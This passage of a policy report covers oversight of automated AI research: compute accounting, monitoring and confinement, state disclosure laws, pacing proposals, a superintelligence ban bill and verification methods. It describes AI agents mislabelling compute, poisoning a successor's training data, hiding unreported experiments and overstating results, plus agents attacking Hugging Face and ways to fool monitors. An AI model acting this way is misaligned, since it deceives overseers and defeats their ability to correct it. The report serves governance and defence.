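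The weak point is the label on each job, because an agent or an ambitious manager could describe a training run as a safety test. Dean and Larsen would have AI and human reviewers classify the jobs and an outside auditor verify the totals. They concluded that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, though extra measures might hold the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough for a secret project. The record would be much more reliable for detecting a careless or runaway agent than for detecting a conspiracy.

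### Keeping a model's flaws out of its successor

A model that helps build its successor can influence the training data, the code and the tests. Davidson worried that a misaligned model would "poison" development by making small changes so that later models shared its aims. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists such sabotage among the main risks of internal models. It also notes that companies keep some internal versions without the usual safeguards, which a malicious employee could misuse.

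A model can also pass flaws to its successor unintentionally. If a model that tends to exaggerate its results writes training examples for its successor, the successor may learn to exaggerate too.

Davidson relied on three protections together. Alignment would keep the model from trying to interfere. Confinement would limit what it could do if it tried anyway, for example by preventing it from running code on large groups of chips. Monitoring would check that its work was harmless and truthful. Broadly, automated systems review the agents' actions, pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks, and call in people who can stop the work. Davidson thought the danger of poisoning begins well before AI speeds up research much, so these protections should grow stronger as AI does more of the work.

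The UK AI Security Institute looked for sabotage by models acting as research assistants and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). That is reassuring about the models it tested, but a company still needs a way to find out if a later model behaves differently. A useful precaution is to keep some tests that the model assisting with the research has neither written nor seen.

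### Outside approval of major decisions

A company with a large AI workforce would decide how fast to improve its models, what its AI researchers should work on, and how much risk to accept, and these decisions would affect everyone. Davidson proposes requiring an outside body to approve the most important ones, through an arrangement public enough to reassure rivals.

Existing American laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers document catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and any measures they take against those risks. Critics cited in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, object that neither law sets substantive requirements for safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

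For approval to be meaningful, reviewers would need to understand the research, see the company's secrets, have the power to refuse and work quickly. If a company makes a major decision every two weeks and a review takes two months, either the company waits or the review becomes a formality.

### A reserved share of computing power

Once AI can do research, a company has to choose how much of that research goes into making AI safer. Davidson suggested that companies commit to using more than twice as much internal inference compute on alignment as on improving AI's abilities. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models, so it roughly measures how much research the AI does on each. Computing power for training models or serving customers would not count.

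A company could drop the commitment if experts agreed that it had found a lasting solution to alignment, or if it was demonstrably at risk of falling behind a less cautious rival that devoted a smaller share of its computing power to alignment. Davidson called the figure somewhat arbitrary and was less sure of this measure than of any of his others. He thought it might be better to require a high standard of alignment than a share of computing power, and he acknowledged that alignment work can be hard to separate from other AI work.

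EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. This is far below Davidson's figure, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers all its research computing and Davidson's covers only running models.

A more modest proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026), calls for commitments to devote 25 per cent of compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on the ECI, an index of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and one forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. ptd took the 25 per cent figure from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. This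 shows that a major industry can bear such a cost, but not how much AI safety needs, and ptd admitted that 25 per cent was not enough.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that can take computing power for safety research from customers or from research into more capable AI. Only the second option delays new abilities, which gives safety work more time but also postpones the benefits to customers. Which option sacrifices less value depends on how much customers would gain from finishing the research into more capable AI.

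In the model's main case, a company that took the computing power from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the danger was smaller to begin with. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not predictions of what a real company would achieve. A more useful result is that, among the simple fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research would work was only slightly worse than choosing one with that knowledge, unless the safety work also made AI more capable.

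That exception makes the definition of safety work important. A company could fill its safety quota with research that makes its models more useful, such as training them to follow instructions better. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves a model's abilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This rule would prevent that, but it would also exclude from the quota some research that a careful company would want to do.

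### One proposed change, step by step

Suppose an agent proposes to replace a tenth of its successor's training examples with ones it has written, and reports that this would cut the cost of training by a fifth. Nobody has noticed that the agent sometimes describes unfinished work as finished, including in some of the examples it wrote.

The agent works in a confined environment, where it can run small experiments but cannot alter the main training run or copy the weights. Its report describes 40 experiments, but the record of computing power used lists 46. Monitoring detects the difference and alerts a researcher, who examines the six unreported experiments and finds that the new examples made small models less honest about their own results.

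The person responsible for the training data now has to explain what the new examples teach, so they read a few hundred and find that several contain the fault. The safety team uses its reserved computing power to train two small models in the same way, except that only one is trained on the new examples. That model exaggerates more often. Staff remove the faulty examples and repeat the comparison, and this time the two models exaggerate equally often.

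Because the change would affect the company's next leading model, an outside body reviews the results before the main training run begins and asks for one more test on a larger model. After training, the company keeps the new model inside its secure network while it runs further tests. If these reveal an unexpected catastrophic ability, the company promptly tells its government.

Several of these steps could fail. The researcher might skim the examples, or the fault might show up only in models much larger than those compared. Even when every step works, a change the agent could have made overnight takes weeks.

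### Delay, money, secrecy and power

Safeguards have already delayed research at OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company halted part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimated that the investigation alone probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

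A company of OpenAI's size can afford these sums. Delay is a bigger burden, because rivals may not share it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A company that bears the expense and delay alone has a reason to look for cheaper or faster safeguards, which is one argument for requiring safeguards of every company.

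Tight security also makes it harder for outside researchers to study the strongest models. They cannot log in to a network that has no outside connection, and a company that guards its research ideas will hesitate to let them publish. Because Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

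The same measures can concentrate power. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that limiting the spread of powerful AI may leave it in the hands of a few. If only a small, vetted group can use a company's best models, that group gains an advantage over everyone else, and fewer people can notice abuse. Requiring outside approval reduces this danger, but every reviewer who sees the company's secrets might leak them. A company cannot have both complete secrecy and effective oversight, so it has to decide which outsiders to trust.

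### Will early safeguards suit later models?

A defence built for the models of 2026 may be useless against those of 2028. Eth and Davidson expected that protections that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient in a software intelligence explosion. A company might spend heavily on the wrong defences and then trust them for too long.

The objection is weak for the safeguards that take longest to build, because a building that keeps out spies, a vetted staff and a complete record of computing jobs remain useful whatever the next model is like. Thiergart and colleagues focused their first draft on such requirements. They also aimed to give companies the option of top security without the full burden of using it from the start, which limits waste if the danger comes late or never.

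Monitoring and tests depend much more on the particular model. A company can replace them faster than a building, but if AI progress speeds up, it might have only weeks to do so. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and hopes that its safeguards will then improve along with the models' abilities. This would solve the problem of speed, but it assumes that the company can trust the models doing this work. If they share a flaw with the models they monitor, making both more capable does not help. A company could use older models that people have studied for longer, but these may miss what a more capable model is doing.

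## Transparency and government preparation

Speed limits and safeguards both depend on facts that mostly stay inside the companies, such as how much of their research AI does and how quickly their unreleased models improve. Some researchers therefore want governments to start by learning these facts and preparing for several outcomes. They think the evidence is too uncertain to justify slowing research yet, and a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. But waiting for certainty is also dangerous, because a speed-up could be far advanced inside a company before anyone outside noticed. So they look for steps that would be worth taking even if AI progress never sped up.

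### Why the experts disagreed

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a private workshop on automated AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues reported that those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability. The other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works:

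- **Compounding gains:** AI raises productivity by perhaps 20 per cent at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, because each improvement helps to automate the next task.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and abilities level off early.
- **Bottlenecks:** AI cannot do certain tasks, such as devising a new research programme, and these limit the speed of everything else.
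- **An expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to need some new kind of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each camp can explain away results it did not expect. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One camp took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect it to improve soon. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks might mean that AI will soon do the remaining tasks too, or only that the tasks easiest to describe and check were automated first.

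The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace is also ambiguous. It suggests that automation makes some difference, but it could be either the start of an intelligence explosion or a burst that ends when the easy tasks run out.

The participants also disagreed about whether AI that could automate AI research would be good at much else. If it could learn a new field from a few examples and practise in simulations, it might transform medicine or manufacturing almost at once. If it needed large amounts of data from each field, or slow trial and error in the real world, governments would have some time to respond after AI research was automated and before the main effects reached other fields. Researchers can partly test this in advance by measuring how much data each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

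Still, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparation should begin. They did not settle on strong recommendations, so Toner and her colleagues set out options. Companies could disclose signs of automation, such as the size of the tasks they give to AI, and share sensitive details only with the government. Governments could protect whistleblowers, write emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and collect intelligence on foreign companies.

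Toner and colleagues also warned that strict disclosure laws could backfire. Some participants with government experience had found companies quite willing to share information informally. A legal duty might give the companies' lawyers more control over what officials hear, and might require companies to keep answering questions that changes in the research had made outdated.

### Measures that help at any speed

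The Institute for Progress study by Fist and colleagues turned this cautious position into 23 measures. Saif Khan worked on both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent. The study's authors proposed that any measure governments take now should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
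- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion lets people who disagree about an intelligence explosion support the same measures. Fist and his colleagues also feared that unprepared governments would overreact. If a serious accident frightened the public, politicians might ban new data centres, which would slow AI research but also block harmless and useful work.

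The measures cover seven areas: transparency, government expertise, plans for managing risk, technology for verifying agreements, society's resilience, the American lead over China, and international cooperation.

One proposal is for Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. Some of them would work inside AI companies, where they could learn about major projects and internal models. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which the proposal treats as more important than the centre's size. The government could use the same experts to assess the risks of AI in hacking or finance, whether or not AI research sped up.

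CAISI would also write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress. These would cover how much risk is unacceptable, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how a company could move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or customer services without ruining its business. One possible threshold is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Companies would not have to follow the guidelines exactly. The guidelines would be useful mainly because officials and companies would already have thought about how to respond immediately after a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

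One proposal for biology was to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new diseases. The system would add metagenomic sequencing to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a germ that nobody knew to look for. The rationale for the proposal was that attackers in biology mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take longer to build. The system would be just as useful against a natural pandemic.

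The government would also build a highly secure data centre, where it could hold a company's most sensitive model in an emergency or test a new one with less risk that it would escape. RAND estimates that a small demonstration centre would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million. CAISI and the disease system would together cost $164 million a year, so these three measures are cheap if the danger is even moderately likely.

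The measures to extend the American lead fit the criteria less well. Fist and his colleagues put that lead at about eight months and thought that tighter chip controls and better protection against copying and theft might extend it to more than two years. American companies could then be more cautious, but they would still be racing one another, and nothing in the proposal obliges them to spend the extra time on safety. Tighter controls might also make China less willing to agree to the joint safety guidelines that Fist and his colleagues want.

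### What companies must disclose

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that an internal model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

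The public cannot request these summaries. Amendments to the bill made the internal risk assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The state now collects the reports through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The bigger gap is that the law does not require companies to report on automated research. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would not have to disclose this, and it would not have to publish a report on a new model until it made the model available outside the company.

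New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act borrows much of California's wording. However, it gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Under the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new state office must approve any reporting schedule other than the quarterly one. The companies pay for the office, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

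The office can also issue rules requiring further reports, so it could probably ask about automated research without a new law. It made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for AI companies, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

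The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering automated AI research, as it includes questions about how each model has helped with work on other models. However, signing is voluntary, and Toner and colleagues judged that the code still does little to reveal how far automation has gone. They added that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which could exclude much of American companies' domestic work.

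In September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Neither state law requires an outside audit. How much the auditors reveal about automated research will depend partly on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027.

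| Measure | What companies do about internal models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, send the state confidential risk summaries and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Describe how each model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate others | Voluntary |
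| White House Accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with a deadline of December 31 |

Fist and colleagues pointed out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that the laws cover involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic then checked its own models for similar behavior and found three cases. If companies had to report such near misses, others could look for the same fault without relying on voluntary disclosure.

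Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal models, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. Both were still proposals as of August.

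### Employees who report a danger

An employee may notice a speed-up before the company reports it, or may know that a company report is false. SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The company may not punish these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

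This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Suppose an engineer who builds training software sees that AI has tripled the company's pace. If the company has lied about following its framework, the engineer can report a violation under California's older whistleblower law. If the company has said nothing, it may have broken no law, and the engineer may have no protection. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as violations of the law.

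### Assessors inside the companies

An outsider can learn more by working inside a company than by reading its reports. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

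In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. If research moves quickly, even a two-month delay could mean that the findings describe a model OpenAI has already replaced.

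Redactions can also make an assessment less useful, as the gaps in METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority, because a bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, while METR has only the access that companies agree to give it. The CAISI staff whom Fist and his colleagues want to place inside companies would at least report to officials who could act on what they learned.

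### Rivals, thieves and routine

Information about automated research could help a rival catch up or show a thief what to steal. Fist and colleagues thought this risk was manageable. Leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most general facts about how models improve, so publishing those facts would change little. Details of one company's automation are more sensitive, but Fist and colleagues thought the public's need to know outweighed the commercial harm. They would still keep some breakthroughs secret, particularly those unknown to foreign companies.

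However, they would not require companies by law to publish figures on automation. They would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblowing, and ask companies to share the rest voluntarily. As Toner and her colleagues had noticed, companies may then publish only the figures that impress investors.

Publishing a figure for the pace of AI progress can affect the race between companies even if it reveals no technique. If a company announces that its pace has doubled, its rivals have reason to hurry. But secrecy can also make them hurry, because they may wrongly fear that they are falling behind. Openness reduces the pressure to race when no company is pulling ahead but may increase it when one is, so it works best alongside an agreed response.

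Giving the most sensitive details only to officials reduces the danger but does not remove it, because each extra copy could be stolen. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan proposed that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials compare reports and notice a problem, but it would also increase the number of people who have to keep the reports secure.

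Reporting can also become routine. A company could send California nearly the same summary every quarter, and a small office might not notice omissions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have to file these summaries. Officials can make uninformative reports harder to write by changing their questions and inviting researchers to testify. Assessors inside the company can compare a report with the work it describes.

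### From information to action

SB 53 gives published promises some legal force by requiring a company to follow its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to stop when AI progress reaches a set speed, the state can fine the company for breaking it. But the company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore allow a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to stop.

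Supporters of transparency reply that its purpose is to let other people act. Officials who see a speed-up coming can activate an emergency plan, and legislators can write better laws. But laws take time. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. If software progress were three times as fast as Eth and Davidson's working estimate, efficiency would double every two months. In 18 months it would double nine times, and the same chips would achieve about 500 times as much.

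At that speed, governments would need to have made the main decisions beforehand. Fist and his colleagues want guidelines from CAISI, which would help by specifying thresholds and responses. But they did not ask companies or the government to commit to any particular guidelines, because they thought the evidence did not yet justify it. If a company crossed a threshold, someone would still have to persuade it to slow down or have the legal power to force it to.

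## Slowing or banning automated AI research

A warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. Supporters of limiting the speed of automated research want companies or governments to set the limit in advance and give somebody the power to enforce it. They disagree about how strict to be. Some would move chips to other work for a while, and others would imprison people who build superintelligent AI.

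### Why limit speed itself

AI research may move too fast for safety tests and new laws to keep up. Anthropic's June 2026 policy essay, which Amodei wrote, opens with the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings* trying to hurry Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Suppose a company takes two months to study a new model and correct its faults. If a new generation arrives every six months, the company has four months to spare. If one arrives every month, each model will be building its successor before the company has finished checking it.

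Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All would be safer if all slowed down, but each does better by going fast, whatever the others do. A binding limit changes that choice only if each company can see that its rivals are obeying it. Otherwise, as Fist and colleagues pointed out, each has a reason to claim it is managing the risks while carrying on as before.

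Some politicians have also lost patience with voluntary promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office noted in a September 2026 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. It argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, and Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise months earlier.

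### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A few days later the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and of Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but were not yet asking anyone to do so.

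Fist and colleagues identified three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace it is a good way to address them. The letter does not specifically justify any of these claims. Fist and colleagues found some evidence that full automation is approaching, but thought the other two claims rested more on argument than on measurement.

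The signatories also did not specify most of what a government would have to decide, including which research to slow, how fast is too fast, who would judge, and what companies should do with the chips and staff that a limit would free. This may be why so many people could sign. Someone who wants a treaty next year and someone who only wants better monitoring equipment could both support the letter. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but expected the need for pacing to arise only "at some point in the future".

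The blogger Mowshowitz quoted that statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but still argued for starting early. He wrote that companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will either fail or have to use much worse methods. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to the letter. It would have the government track AI's ability to improve itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking would help officials judge when a limit was needed, though it would not by itself slow anyone down.

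### What company leaders have offered

Most leaders who support slowing down do so on the condition that others slow down too. In January 2026 Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences.

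On September 12, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, though he still rejects a pause. He had earlier doubted that a deal was possible, arguing that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going because nobody could enforce an agreement against them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026) reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. A few days before his call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

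Company leaders who promise to slow down if everyone else does are not obliged to act until everyone else agrees. But their promise weakens one objection to a law, because a law that bound every company would meet much of their condition.

### Forms a limit could take

A government could cap the computing power that each company uses for automated research. A cap of 100,000 chips, for example, might be half of what a company had been using. In Cotra's simple economic model, a company with human researchers would then keep about 70 per cent of its pace, while one with AI researchers would keep only 50 per cent, because it would lose half its workforce as well as half its experiments. In this model, a cap would therefore slow companies more as they automated more of their research.

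Software progress would gradually undo a cap on a company's chips. If efficiency doubled every six months, 100,000 chips could run four times as many AI researchers after a year. To hold the number of AI researchers constant, officials would have to halve the cap every six months, and they would need to know the company's real rate of software progress to set the right schedule.

A mandatory interval between model generations would not require measuring the pace of progress. If companies had to wait six months before a new model could help to build the next, there could be no more than about four generations in two years. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much milder version. But a generation is hard to define, because companies keep improving models after their main training, and many small updates can add up to a new model. Companies might also try to make each generation a larger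 advance.

In an Institute for Progress study, Fist and colleagues proposed slowing AI research if certain conditions are met. Experts would first specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Possible thresholds include an AI that could design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap equipment, and a series of incidents in which misaligned AI caused a set amount of harm. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

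This rule might still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. It would only need to prevent extreme cases, such as a jump the size of Claude Mythos every day. This makes it the least demanding kind of limit, and probably the easiest to agree on. The study does not settle what incentives would persuade a company to give up its fastest research when that research was most valuable.

A pause would temporarily stop the most advanced AI development. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced plans in September 2026 for a temporary ban on recursive AI. A pause needs a condition for ending it, or it can become permanent by default. A permanent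 ban avoids that problem, but its drafters have to define exactly what they are forbidding.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026, that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. People generally use the word for AI well beyond human ability, so including AI that can only "match" it makes the definition broader than the bill's title suggests.

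Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposal that would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The department would monitor leading models throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

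The bill restricts automated research mainly through a list of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and use inside a company would count. One trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this trait describes existing models. The sponsors themselves said when they introduced the bill that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

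This objection is strong. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. But a model that automates AI research does so largely through skill at programming and analysis, which hospitals and drug companies also want, so the department could not easily remove one use and keep the other. A rule against certain activities, such as letting AI run a training programme without human approval, would be easier to reconcile with Casar's aims than a rule against a capacity.

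Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In early November, the day after METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, he wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so the drafters of a narrower bill would still have to define the term, which is the hardest part.

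A broad ban has little chance under President Trump. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins. Even some safety advocates had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

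### How anyone would check

American courts could already enforce a domestic limit through the threat of legal action. An agreement with China would require each side to verify the other's compliance, and software research is hard to observe from outside. A large training run keeps many chips busy in a recognisable way, but automated research consists mostly of trained models writing code, reading results and running small experiments, which looks much like serving customers.

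Fist and colleagues compared several ways of checking how a rival uses its chips. They thought a reliable agreement made now would require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, so pacing might become "a euphemism for pausing".

| Method | How it works | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Officials use sales records, satellite images and spies to find large groups of chips | What the chips are doing, and chips that somebody smuggled or bought before tracking began |
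| Power meters | Training and running a finished model draw electricity in different patterns | Research done by finished models, and training disguised to look like ordinary use |
| Reports from the chip | Secure hardware confirms facts about the code it is running | Chips without the hardware, and the purpose of permitted code |
| Spot checks | Software reruns a small sample of jobs and compares the results | Work at unreported sites, and what an honestly recorded job was for |
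| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads secret records, reports only whether the company complied, and wipes its memory | Records that the company withholds, and text written to trick the inspector |

Suppose two countries agree that no company may use more than a tenth of its chips for automated research. They could count a company's chips by tracking them, use power meters to show that most are running finished models, identify those models through the chips themselves, and confirm with spot checks that the outputs are genuine. These checks would not reveal whether a model was helping a bank's programmers or designing its own successor. An AI inspector could read the jobs and judge their purpose, but the company would have a strong incentive to make them look harmless. Human inspectors could question the staff, but they could not read everything that thousands of agents produced, and they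 would see trade secrets.

The rules that best fit the danger are not the easiest to verify. Inspectors can check a limit on very large training runs more easily than a limit on automated research, but a limit on training runs would leave much of that research unrestricted. Fist and colleagues described a rule that would allow a certain kind of training only when its aim was to improve alignment, but they thought the rule might be impossible to verify, even in principle.

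They still expected better technology to provide more options, but most of it hardly exists yet. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They proposed a consortium of government, companies and charities, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to decide what would need to be verified under agreements and by when. The consortium would lend out advanced hardware for testing, since a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It would also build a pilot data centre whose use outsiders could check from end to end.

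It would also hold a contest in which each team receives a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others, for example to run finished models but train no new ones. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This should expose weak designs before a government relies on them, although no contest can reproduce what a state's intelligence services would try.

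Separately, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop complete prototypes. Its predecessor ran Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. This precedent is encouraging, but verifying an AI agreement would be harder, because a nuclear explosion sends out shock waves and radiation that instruments can detect from far away. Intelligence agencies would still have to search for unreported data centres, which meters could not monitor. They would also have to do most of the checking if governments needed an agreement before the new technology was ready.

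### Lost benefits

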